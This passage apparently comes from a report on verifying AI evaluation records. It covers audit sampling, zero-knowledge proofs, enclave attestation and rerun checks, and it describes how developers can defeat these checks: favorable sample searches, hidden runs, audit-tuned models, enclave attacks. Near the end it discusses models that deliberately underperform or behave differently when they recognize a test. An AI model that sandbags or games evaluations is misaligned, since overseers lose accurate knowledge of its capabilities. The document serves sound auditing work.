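Suppose transcript 1,204 records a successful break-in. The verifier wants to check the pass, but the developer does not want to circulate the attack. It can split the transcript into fields, each with its own salt:

```
field             what the verifier receives
task              text and salt
system prompt     text and salt
exploit code      digest only
tool output       text and salt
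final answer      text and salt
score             text and salt
```

The six field digests form a small Merkle tree, and its root replaces x₁₂₀₄ in the leaf. The verifier hashes the five fields it has, uses the developer's digest for the sixth, and checks that the six digests lead to the published root. Separate salts matter most for the score, because it has only two possible values.

The verifier then knows that the exploit code has not changed since the stamp, but cannot judge anything that depends on its contents. For example, the verifier cannot tell whether the model used the flaw that the task was about or found a password left on the server by mistake. If the developer withholds the tool output or the system prompt, the verifier cannot tell whether the server crashed or whether the developer told the model to hold back, respectively.

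The developer could also abuse the format by moving an embarrassing passage into the exploit field. The digest doesn't even show how long that field is. The manifest should therefore define the fields before the run, and each transcript should record their lengths. A specialist whom both sides trust could also read the withheld field, check its digest and confirm that it contains only exploit code.

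### Auditing a random sample

Opening everything would expose too much, and a careful human review of 2,000 transcripts would take months. Suppose the developer scored 20 of them wrongly, and the verifier opens 300 at random. The chance that the sample misses all 20 is

(1980/2000) × (1979/1999) × ... × (1681/1701) ≈ 3.8%

with one factor for each transcript opened. The sample therefore finds at least one wrong score with a probability of about 96%. The table gives the same probability for other cases.

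| Wrong scores among 2,000 | Sample of 30 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 10% | 28% |
| 20 | 26% | 64% | 96% |
| 120 | 85% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

The last row shows the developer that turned 120 passes into fails to get under its 35% limit. A few days' work would probably expose those changes. The first row shows a developer with 702 passes that changed only two of them to reach 700. Sampling is poor at catching so few changes, so a verifier should open many more transcripts when the result is close to a threshold.

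If all 300 scores are right, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 18 of the 2,000 are wrong. Correcting them would move the pass rate by no more than 0.9 percentage points.

Separate fields make sampling more efficient. The developer can open all 2,000 scores and nothing else, which lets the verifier recompute the 31%. A verifier who suspects that some passes were recorded as fails can then sample only from the 1,380 recorded fails. If 120 of those are false, a sample of 30 catches at least one about 94% of the time, compared with 85% when sampling from all 2,000.

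### Drawing the sample

The developer must commit to all the transcripts before it learns which 300 the verifier will open. Otherwise it could score those 300 honestly and alter the rest.

The verifier can pick the numbers itself after the developer publishes the root. That should satisfy this verifier, but others might suspect that the two had agreed on the sample beforehand. Computing the numbers from the root instead, as H(root, 1), H(root, 2) and so on, would let anyone repeat the calculation, but it would also let the developer search for a root whose sample misses all 20 wrong scores. About one sample in 26 does. For each try, the developer only has to change one salt, recompute a dozen hashes and check the new sample, and it will need 26 tries on average.

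Song's design chooses samples by hashing the developer's own data, and allows for a developer who makes 2⁶⁴ tries at getting a favorable sample. This works because Song only aims to catch cheating that affects at least half of the computation. Each sampled piece then has at least an even chance of exposing the cheating, so the chance that 105 samples all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per try. To get similar protection against 20 wrong scores, the verifier would have to open about 1,940 of the 2,000 transcripts.

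A randomness beacon avoids the problem. If the developer publishes the root at 21:00, the manifest can specify in advance that the 22:00 pulse, v, will determine the sample. The sample is then the remainders when H(v, 1), H(v, 2) and so on are divided by 2,000, skipping repeats. The developer must also have only one official root. Otherwise it could prepare 26 records before 22:00 and present whichever one has a clean sample.

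If the developer cannot or will not open a transcript, the verifier should count it as wrong. A sample of 300 would contain three of the 20 wrong scores on average, and a developer allowed to excuse those three transcripts as lost files would escape detection.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties it needs: an honest prover always convinces the verifier, a prover without valid evidence almost never does, and the verifier learns only that the evidence exists.

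For example, a developer can commit to a result using the toy Pedersen commitment C = gᵐ × hʳ mod 23, where g = 2, h = 3, and m is 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If the developer commits to a fail with r = 6, then C = 2⁰ × 3⁶ mod 23 = 16. The developer wants to prove that C contains a fail without revealing r.

1. The developer draws a random k, say 4, and sends T = hᵏ mod 23 = 12.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, say 5.
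3. The developer sends z = k + c × r = 34. The powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, so it can send the remainder, 1.
4. The verifier checks that hᶻ = T × Cᶜ mod 23. Here 3¹ = 3, and 12 × 16⁵ mod 23 is also 3.

If a developer could answer two different challenges for the same T, it could subtract one answer from the other and work out r. So if it does not know an r that makes C a commitment to a fail, it can prepare for at most one challenge. In the toy version, that challenge would come up one time in 11, but with full-sized numbers the chance is negligible.

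The verifier learns nothing about r because it could have written the whole conversation alone, by choosing z and c first and then computing the T that fits. The conversation is convincing only because the developer had to send T before seeing c.

The developer can use the same trick to prove that C contains either 0 or 1 without revealing which. It runs the exchange twice, once for each value. It answers honestly for the true value, and for the false value it chooses the challenge and answer first. The verifier sends one number and requires the two challenges to add up to it, so the developer can choose only one of them freely.

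### Proving the pass rate

The developer can now prove the 31% without revealing any individual score. It publishes a Pedersen commitment to each of the 2,000 scores and proves that each contains 0 or 1. It then multiplies the commitments and opens the product as 620. Without the proofs that each score is 0 or 1, a developer with only 500 passes could record a score of 120 for one failed attempt and still open the total as 620.

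This proof shows that the committed scores average 31%, but the scores could still be wrong. To show that they follow from the transcripts, the proof would also have to cover the scoring. That is feasible if scoring means comparing an answer with a stored password, but it takes a lot of computation if a language model did the grading.

### Proving what a model wrote

The developer could also prove that the model with the committed weights produced a given transcript. For a calculation this large, the developer writes every step as a simple equation, commits to all the intermediate numbers, and proves that the equations hold by checking random combinations of them. The developer computes each challenge by hashing its own earlier messages, so no verifier has to be online. A short proof of this kind is called a zkSNARK.

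South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, were the first to apply zero-knowledge proofs to test results for many kinds of model. Each proof contained a hash of the secret weights, so anyone could check that the same model had produced every answer. The simplest package revealed all the answers and took up less than 100 megabytes for a small model that reads handwritten digits. A further proof could hide the answers and reveal only the accuracy. South and colleagues also suggested running the model at normal speed and proving the results later, perhaps only when somebody challenged one.

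Their examples were tiny by current standards. The largest kind of language model they tried was nanoGPT, a small copy of GPT-2, and every token (the short piece of text a model writes at each step) needed a separate proof. Their toolkit, EZKL, also scales badly. In a test reported in *NanoZK* (2026), it ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine while handling a single small component.

Large models are now within reach. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company and its collaborators tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, or 1,000 tokens in nine seconds.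 Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the other costs:

- The developer spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, which covers roughly 16 million requests.
- Each request of 1,024 tokens needs a proof of 18.78 megabytes, which takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

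The team proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but does not promise that the running code matches the protocol exactly.

FlashProve does not yet suit an evaluation like the cyber test, where a hacking attempt can easily run to tens of thousands of tokens. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the token that follows. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and a reply still passes if the developer cuts it short.

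Solberg's own system covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops. On one GPU, it proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. One GPU would need about nine days to prove all 2,000 transcripts if each had 16,384 tokens. Proving a random sample of 300 would take 33 hours. If 20 of the 2,000 transcripts came from the wrong model, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of 96%.

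Sable is not zero-knowledge, though. Each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights of a secret model. Ten tests of 2,000 attempts each would be enough, so for now Sable mainly suits auditors of open models. The proofs are also large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes each.

Both systems prove calculations with whole numbers, because the rounding in ordinary AI software varies from run to run. The developer has to convert the model first, which changes it slightly. Solberg's version of one model chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. Conversion lowered two newer models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points. If the developer ran the cyber test on the original model and proved the results on the converted one, many transcripts would not match. It would have to run the test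 on the converted model, and the result would then apply to a model it might not sell.

The equations in Solberg's system hold only modulo a prime of about 2³¹, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A developer could exploit this to pass off a wrong calculation, so the system also proves that no number is large enough to wrap.

Even a perfect proof covers only the test the developer ran. Luck and colleagues built a model that scored over 99% on an audit set known in advance and less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

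### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Several designs from 2026 avoid most of this cost by checking only part of the calculation or only some of the replies.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks a few replies with a test that tolerates rounding errors. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model and, with every reply, commits to a small log of the probabilities behind each choice of token. An auditor who has posed as an ordinary customer can then demand a proof of how far those probabilities were from the full-precision model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For honest runs of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens. Rounding the weights to 8 bits raised this to 1.7%, and substituting a much smaller model raised it to 11%.

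The test flags a reply that has too many large distances. It caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of the replies from 8-bit models, and between 42% and 99% of those from smaller ones. Guo and colleagues estimate that it would wrongly flag fewer than one honest reply in 100,000. Low detection rates can be enough for a busy service. If the provider cheats on a fraction α of its replies and the test catches each with probability d, the number of audits needed to leave a chance η of escape is

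N = log η / log(1 − αd)

With α = 10%, d = 1% and η = 5%, N is about 3,000, no matter how many billions of replies the provider sends. Keeping the logs slows an honest provider by less than 1%. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original reply, but the provider produces very few. In the prototype, an enclave (a hardware-protected part of a processor) did the calculation, so the verifier has to trust the chip rather than rely on mathematics.

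These assumptions fit a busy commercial service better than an evaluation. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of replies, and can't recognize the auditor. A developer running its own evaluation knows which replies matter. If it used an 8-bit model for 20 of the 2,000 attempts, and the test had a 1.3% chance of catching each one, checking all 2,000 would expose the fraud only 23% of the time. If it used a much smaller model for those 20, the test would almost certainly catch it.

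Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, open a few of the model's internal numbers instead. A neural network computes its numbers in layers. Each number is a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, put through a simple function. The provider commits to the weights in one Merkle tree and to every number in the calculation in another. The verifier then works backwards:

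1. It picks a random number in the last layer.
2. The provider opens that number, the numbers that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
3. The verifier repeats the sum and checks that it matches.
4. It picks one of the feeding numbers at random and does the same again, until it reaches the input.

Checking isolated numbers would be less effective, because a false calculation often differs from the true one only in the late layers. Anchuri and colleagues report that their method takes milliseconds to produce a proof, compared with minutes for full cryptographic proofs, but its proofs are moderately larger. They report a proving time of around 15 minutes for zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, on a language model with up to 13 billion weights.

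The method reliably caught providers that had used a model with very different behavior. Three other, more inventive attacks also failed, including two that forged the internal numbers. But Anchuri and colleagues have no proof that the method would catch subtler changes to a language model's output, and they expect a random path to miss many of them. A developer changing one line of a transcript would be making this kind of change. The opened numbers also reveal parts of the model.

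If two parties each run the model and disagree about the output, a different protocol from Anchuri and colleagues identifies which one is right in a few steps, provided one of them is honest. An outside evaluator with its own copy of the weights could use this to challenge the developer.

CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, is for models whose weights are public. The provider commits to its computation while the model runs, which adds 12% to 14% to the running time. A client can later check a reply from a model with 70 billion weights on an ordinary processor in 1.3 milliseconds per token, or about 21 seconds for 16,384 tokens.

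Song's design hides the weights and works with ordinary AI software, but by default a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

For the cyber test, full proofs on a random sample of transcripts are probably better when the model is open and the transcripts are short enough. The methods that need less computation are more useful for confirming that the developer did not swap in an entirely different model.

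### What leaks anyway

Competitors can learn something about the developer's work just from the number and timing of entries in a log. They learn more when the developer opens parts of the log or proves statements about it.

The sizes of encrypted files can reveal results. If the developer deposits encrypted transcripts with an auditor, a 300-byte file is probably a refusal and a 300-kilobyte file is probably a long attack. Padding all the files to the same size prevents this but takes more storage. Proof sizes can also reveal the design of the model, because a larger model often needs a larger proof. *NanoZK* keeps the proof for each component at about 3.5 kilobytes regardless of the component's size, but the number of components could still reveal the number of layers.

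If the developer withholds exploit code only from successful attempts, every withheld field reveals a pass, so the developer should withhold the same fields from every transcript. A proof system can leak information in a similar way if honest proofs sometimes fail. Song notes that whether a proof fails can depend on the model's hidden calculations, so an outsider who sends enough requests could learn about them from the pattern of failures. The time a proof takes to arrive can also depend on these calculations and leak information about them.

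Small disclosures also add up. If ten verifiers each draw their own sample of 300 and later pool what they saw, they will have seen about 80% of the transcripts, compared with 15% if they all use the sample from the 22:00 pulse.

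## Whether the recorded run took place and was a fair test

If the developer had a language model invent all 2,000 transcripts, it could hash, log and timestamp them like real ones. An auditor who opened 300 at random would find that every score matched its transcript. To expose the fraud, the verifier needs evidence that the committed model produced the text. Zero-knowledge proofs can provide this evidence, but they still require a lot of computation for long transcripts. The developer could instead run the test on a chip that signs a statement of what it ran, or let the verifier repeat part of the run afterwards.

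### A signed statement from the chip

The signed statement, called an attestation, comes from an enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The machine's owner never learns the private key. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, so the owner should not be able to read the weights or the tasks either.

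For the cyber test, attestation could work like this:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing control to it, from the firmware up to the harness. The result is called the measurement. Like the head of a hash chain, it changes if any layer changes.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys.
3. The verifier sends a nonce. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the enclave's new public key.
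4. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the evaluator does the same with the tasks.
5. The enclave hashes the weights and tasks and runs the test. The chip then signs a second report with both digests, the root of the transcripts and the number of passes.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the verifier to make: the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement is the expected one, and the nonce is fresh. The nonce prevents the developer from reusing an old report. The public key in the report prevents the developer from showing a valid report from a real enclave while having the evaluator send the tasks to an ordinary computer.

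An outsider can check which software a measurement stands for by building that software from its source code and computing the measurement again. This requires a reproducible build, which gives exactly the same bits to everyone who compiles the same source. Not everyone has to check, because a single honest person who gets a different value and publishes it can expose a substitution. The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer for those layers, but it already relies on the manufacturer's certificate.

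Someone also has to read the measured code, because if it allows remote logins, an administrator could log in after the chip has signed the report and change the harness. The practice servers should run in enclaves too. If they ran on ordinary machines, the developer could make them return invented replies, and the chip would sign genuine transcripts of a model attacking fake servers.

### The double-blind pilot

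An outside evaluator usually has to send its tasks to the developer, which could train on them, by accident or on purpose. The developer could send its weights to the evaluator instead, but it will rarely take that risk. Enclaves can keep both the tasks and the weights secret during a test. Trask and colleagues reported the first such test of a company's proprietary model on another organization's private benchmark.

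The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and were from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered topics such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google streamed the weights into an enclave on its own cloud. The enclave used one NVIDIA H100 chip and an Intel processor with encrypted memory. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts beforehand, then decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model, with private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

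The procedure lets each side hide parts of its code as well as its data. Software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Nothing runs until both sides approve. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the pilot:

- Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and replacing it with open code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI could not inspect all of it or check all of it against the approved list, and accepted this.
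- Outsiders cannot reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, although its source is open, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the report, so AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. The pilot is better evidence that two organizations can work together this way than that an outsider would catch a developer cheating. The paper reports no scores. It puts the computing overhead below 5%, citing NVIDIA engineers, and describes legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. The next step is to extend one enclave system across many chips, which the largest models need.

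### What an attested test costs

An earlier prototype did measure costs. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran three standard benchmarks inside an Amazon enclave, with 500 prompts from each. The model was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits each because the enclave had little memory. The enclave had no GPU, so they compared it with ordinary processors as well as with a GPU running the 16-bit model:

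| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. Overall, the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with ordinary processors. If each of the 2,000 cyber attempts used 16,384 tokens, one enclave would take about 206 days and cost about $1,900, while the GPU would take less than two days and cost $39. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

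In their protocol, an enclave can also round the weights before the test and sign a statement linking the digests of the full and rounded models. The statement shows where the rounded model came from, but not that it is equally capable. The rounded model scored about seven points lower than the full one, partly because of the rounding, and a gap of that size could easily put a dangerous model below a 35% limit. After the test, an enclave can sign each reply to a customer together with the digest of the model and its test result. The owner of a self-driving car could use these signatures in court to show that the model driving at the time of an accident was the one that had passed the test.

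The developer could also run the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a verifier could choose which one to trust. This would make forgery harder but leaks more likely, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the weights and the tasks.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Several research teams published physical attacks on enclaves in 2025. KU Leuven announced one that used a module costing less than 50 euros. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a later attack, TEE.fail, was also cheap and simple, and defeated the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on enclaves in the main processor.

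In response, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products were never meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation.

That position may be reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company, whose staff have little reason to tamper with it. It is a serious problem for evaluation records, because a developer that tests its model in its own data center has the physical access and the motive to tamper. The enclave should be in a building the developer does not control, and preferably not one owned by its business partner.

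Attestation reports can sometimes be forged without physical access to the machine. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on a flaw in AMD's enclaves that let a malicious cloud host do this. Outsiders also have trouble looking for such flaws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's enclave system for GPUs, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. A verifier who examines a three-year-old attestation should therefore check whether anyone has since found a way to forge reports from that type of chip.

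In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a sturdier design that seals the AI chip, its memory and a small open-source processor in an enclosure that erases its signing key if anyone tampers with it. They want the enclosure to withstand tampering even by governments, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

### Rerunning a sample

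A verifier with access to the committed weights can check transcripts without trusting the chip that ran the test. The verifier can give the model the same tasks and compare the answers, but a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because rounding differences often make even honest reruns diverge.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) check each token against the recorded text before it, so one difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison. The verifier feeds the whole transcript to the model, which computes the token it would have chosen at every position. This is faster than generating the text again, often by three to five times, because the model can process all the positions at once.

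The method uses the seed from the original run. Many systems choose a token by giving each candidate a score, adding random noise computed from the seed, and taking the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed can compute the same noise. In this example, with invented numbers, the model is choosing the next word of a plan:

| Candidate | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
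| exploit | 3.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| scan | 4.1 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| wait | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The verifier's model picks "exploit". If the transcript has "exploit" too, the gap is zero. If it has "scan", the gap is 0.1, and rounding could easily explain it. If it has "wait", the gap is 2.3, and rounding almost certainly can't.

Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs, and where they differed, usually only two or three candidates were plausible. The verifier sets the largest acceptable average gap by first running the model honestly on every type of hardware it accepts and measuring the gaps. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect.

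For the 30-billion-weight model, the method could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting when the honest runs came from different types of chip, because those runs already varied too much. It could detect the increase when the verifier used the same chips and software as the original run. One software package, though run honestly, produced differences as large as those from deliberately reducing numerical precision, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. They conclude that users have to decide which differences are acceptable. A developer and a verifier should agree on this before the test, since afterwards each will prefer the threshold that suits it.

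If another language model had invented the transcripts, far more tokens would probably fail to match. A small edit is harder to detect from an average, because a genuine transcript of 16,384 tokens could contain about 300 mismatches, and rewriting one line would add only a few more. Some of the added mismatches would probably have very large gaps, so the verifier should check the largest gaps as well as the average.

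Without the seed, the verifier can check only whether the text is likely for that model, and a cheating developer can get around that check. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the randomness of a rounded model so that its text looked as likely as the original's, and the check then did little better than chance. The seeds should come from a randomness beacon so that the developer cannot pick favorable ones.

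Karvonen and colleagues also tested having the developer save fingerprints of the model's internal numbers during the run. These fingerprints need no seed and exposed the 4-bit model after only two tokens. However, a developer could write any text, feed it to the real model and save valid fingerprints. The fingerprints therefore show that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

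All of these checks take the model's input as given. In the cyber test, much of that input comes from the practice servers. Suppose the model broke into a server, and the developer replaced the server's reply with "access denied" and let the model continue. The model would still have written every word attributed to it, so the checks would pass. To catch this, the verifier has to restore the server from its container image, send it the recorded commands and compare its replies with the recorded ones.

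### A test that the developer has already seen

A genuine run can still be a misleading test. A developer that knows the questions in advance can build a model that behaves well on those questions and differently on all others. Luck and colleagues used this method to build the model that scored over 99% on a known audit set and less than 30% on fresh data.

Their main example is an insurance company that saves money by denying claims. An auditor will test its model on a set of claims and requires 95% accuracy. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. If the company knows the auditor's claims, it can do the following:

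1. It puts every audit claim in its training data with the correct decision.
2. For each number in each claim, such as the patient's age, it adds two near-copies of the claim, one with that number slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. It labels all of these "deny".
3. It trains the tree in the normal way until the tree fits the data perfectly.

With 1,000 audit claims of 20 numbers each, this adds 40,000 near-copies. The finished tree gets every audit claim right but approves other claims only if they are almost identical to one of these. Luck and colleagues proved this mathematically.

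The researchers tested variations of the attack on public datasets about subjects such as employment, credit and crime. In one variation, models treated men and women almost equally on the audit data and about as unequally as possible on other data. The attack also worked when the company knew only part of the audit set.

The usual cryptographic checks would not have caught any of this. A commitment would show that the company never switched models, and a zero-knowledge proof would correctly confirm the 99%. Even a proof that the company trained the model properly would be valid, because the company manipulated only the data. Comparing the training data statistically with the audit data did not help either, since the company could add more copies of the audit claims until the averages matched.

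Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes for certifying models cryptographically. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used a public dataset, as the schemes' designers had suggested. The other three resisted the attack, including one that makes the company commit to its model before the customer reveals the test data. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in the vulnerable schemes is sound, but it guarantees less than an auditor needs.

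The mathematical proof covers only decision trees, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary. But the developer of a language model could simply train it on the test questions. Trask and colleagues cite Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. A developer that wanted a low score on the cyber test could likewise train its model to fail those 400 tasks and leave its other hacking skills intact.

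### Committing to the model before drawing the tasks

The developer commits to the model before the auditor draws fresh test data, so the developer cannot tailor the model to the test. The developer then proves how the committed model performs on that data.

A single timestamp on a manifest that lists both the weights and the tasks does not show that the weights were fixed before the developer had the tasks, because the developer may have had them for months. The developer should first get a separate timestamp on the weights. The evaluator could then use a later beacon pulse to draw 400 tasks from a larger private collection. The evaluator should commit to that collection before learning anything about the model, so that it cannot favor tasks on which the model is known to be weak.

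Fresh data makes the result apply to similar tasks outside the test, but only within a margin of error. If the auditor draws n tasks at random, the chance that the measured pass rate differs from the rate over the whole collection by more than δ is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 tasks, the chance that the measured pass rate differs from the true rate by more than δ = 0.02 is at most about 0.07%. With 400 tasks, the same confidence requires δ = 0.1. A measured pass rate of 31% would then be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 21% to 41%, which could be above or below the developer's 35% limit. The formula is cautious, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller. Running each task five times may not reduce it much, because most of it may come from which tasks the evaluator drew.

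The main drawback is that test data is usually fresh for only one audit, because the developer sees it during the audit. New hacking tasks are expensive to make. A double-blind test would let an evaluator reuse its tasks, provided that the enclave stays secure and the developer never sees the transcripts. The developer could then no longer keep the files, as it usually does.

### Weak tests and models that hold back

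A test may be too weak to show what the model can do, even if the developer is honest, the run is attested and the tasks are fresh. If the harness gives the model 30 steps for a task that needs 50, the model will fail, but every hash and signature will still be valid. Similarly, Bicakci writes that when AI systems score grant proposals, attestation can show which model and scoring rules an agency used, but not that the evaluation was fair or scientifically correct.

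A complete record at least lets the verifier see how weak the test was and rerun it under better conditions, which would be impossible if the developer had kept only the scores. The harness shows the limit of 30 steps, and the transcripts show how many attempts reached it. Suppose 600 of the 1,380 failures reached the limit. The verifier could rerun those 600 with the committed weights and a limit of 100 steps. If 100 of them then succeeded, the pass rate would rise from 31% to 36%, above the developer's limit for the pass rate. The verifier could also try better prompts and tools that did not exist during the original test.

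A model that deliberately performs below its ability is much harder to detect, because its transcripts would be genuine and a rerun with the same prompts would reproduce the same failures. The developer may have trained it to underperform, or the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Petrie and colleagues describe making evaluations robust against models trained to underperform as "a very difficult open problem". They suggest that secure hardware might verify that no such training took place, but expect this to be very difficult without exposing the developer's secrets.

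A verifier with the weights could briefly train a copy of the model on similar hacking tasks. If its pass rate jumped from 31% to 60% after a few examples, the model probably had the skill already. If the rate hardly changed, that would be weaker evidence that the model lacked the skill, because the training might have failed to bring it out.

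## Runs that were never recorded

A record can pass every check described so far and still mislead because it omits runs. Suppose the weights match, the timestamps are genuine and a rerun reproduces the transcripts, but the developer ran the cyber test four times that week and logged only the run with 620 passes. A record is complete if it contains every run that took place, and completeness is the hardest property for a verifier to establish.

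### Why the log can't settle it

One developer runs a test once and logs it. Another does the same, but also runs the test three more times on a server that sends nothing to the log. The two logs can be identical bit for bit, so any check on them must give the same result for both developers. Inclusion proofs, consistency proofs, timestamps and countersignatures all concern entries that exist. To learn about the three hidden runs, the verifier needs evidence from outside the log, which could come from the tasks, chips and network traffic the runs used, or from the people who started them.

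The developer can also hide results that it did record. Suppose it publishes ten salted commitments, each to the result of a different run, and later opens only the one that contains 31%. The opening is valid and the timestamp is real. Similarly, a stock forecaster could publish 1,024 commitments, one for each combination of rises and falls in ten markets, then open only the one that came true. Unlike the trick of giving twelve election predictions the same MD5 digest, this one works even with a perfect hash function.

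A verifier can catch selective opening by counting commitments. If all ten are in one official log, the verifier can see that nine remain unopened, and the developer has to explain why. But a developer that publishes only one root per day, so that competitors cannot count its tests, could put all ten results under the same root and open one. An auditor should therefore ask in confidence for every leaf digest under the root (only 64 kilobytes for 2,000 leaves), recompute the root and count the leaves. The developer then has to open at least the label and score of each leaf.

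### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented case of unreported test results comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates a score for each model from these votes, much like a chess rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test many unnamed variants of a model there, publish the score of the one they released and keep the other scores private. In a sample of about 5,800 votes from January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images.

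Each measured score is partly skill and partly luck. If a company tests two or more variants and publishes only the best score, the expected score is higher than for a single test as long as scores vary, even if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

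Arena, which runs the site, correctly replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one benefits from this noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model. It says any company may test as many variants as the site can handle. It also promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive if the company had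 tested more than ten models in parallel. Willison was disappointed by Arena's first reply because he thought it skipped the main point, that companies could submit dozens of models and pick the best score.

Arena is probably right that fresh votes remove most of the luck, but they don't show how many variants a company tried or how the rest performed. However, Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's variants, so their count shows that Meta could choose among them, not how much it gained by doing so. Many of them also work for Cohere, a competitor. Unlike an Arena score, an evaluation record gets no new votes after publication, so any luck in the developer's 31% remains.

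### When the lowest score is the best one

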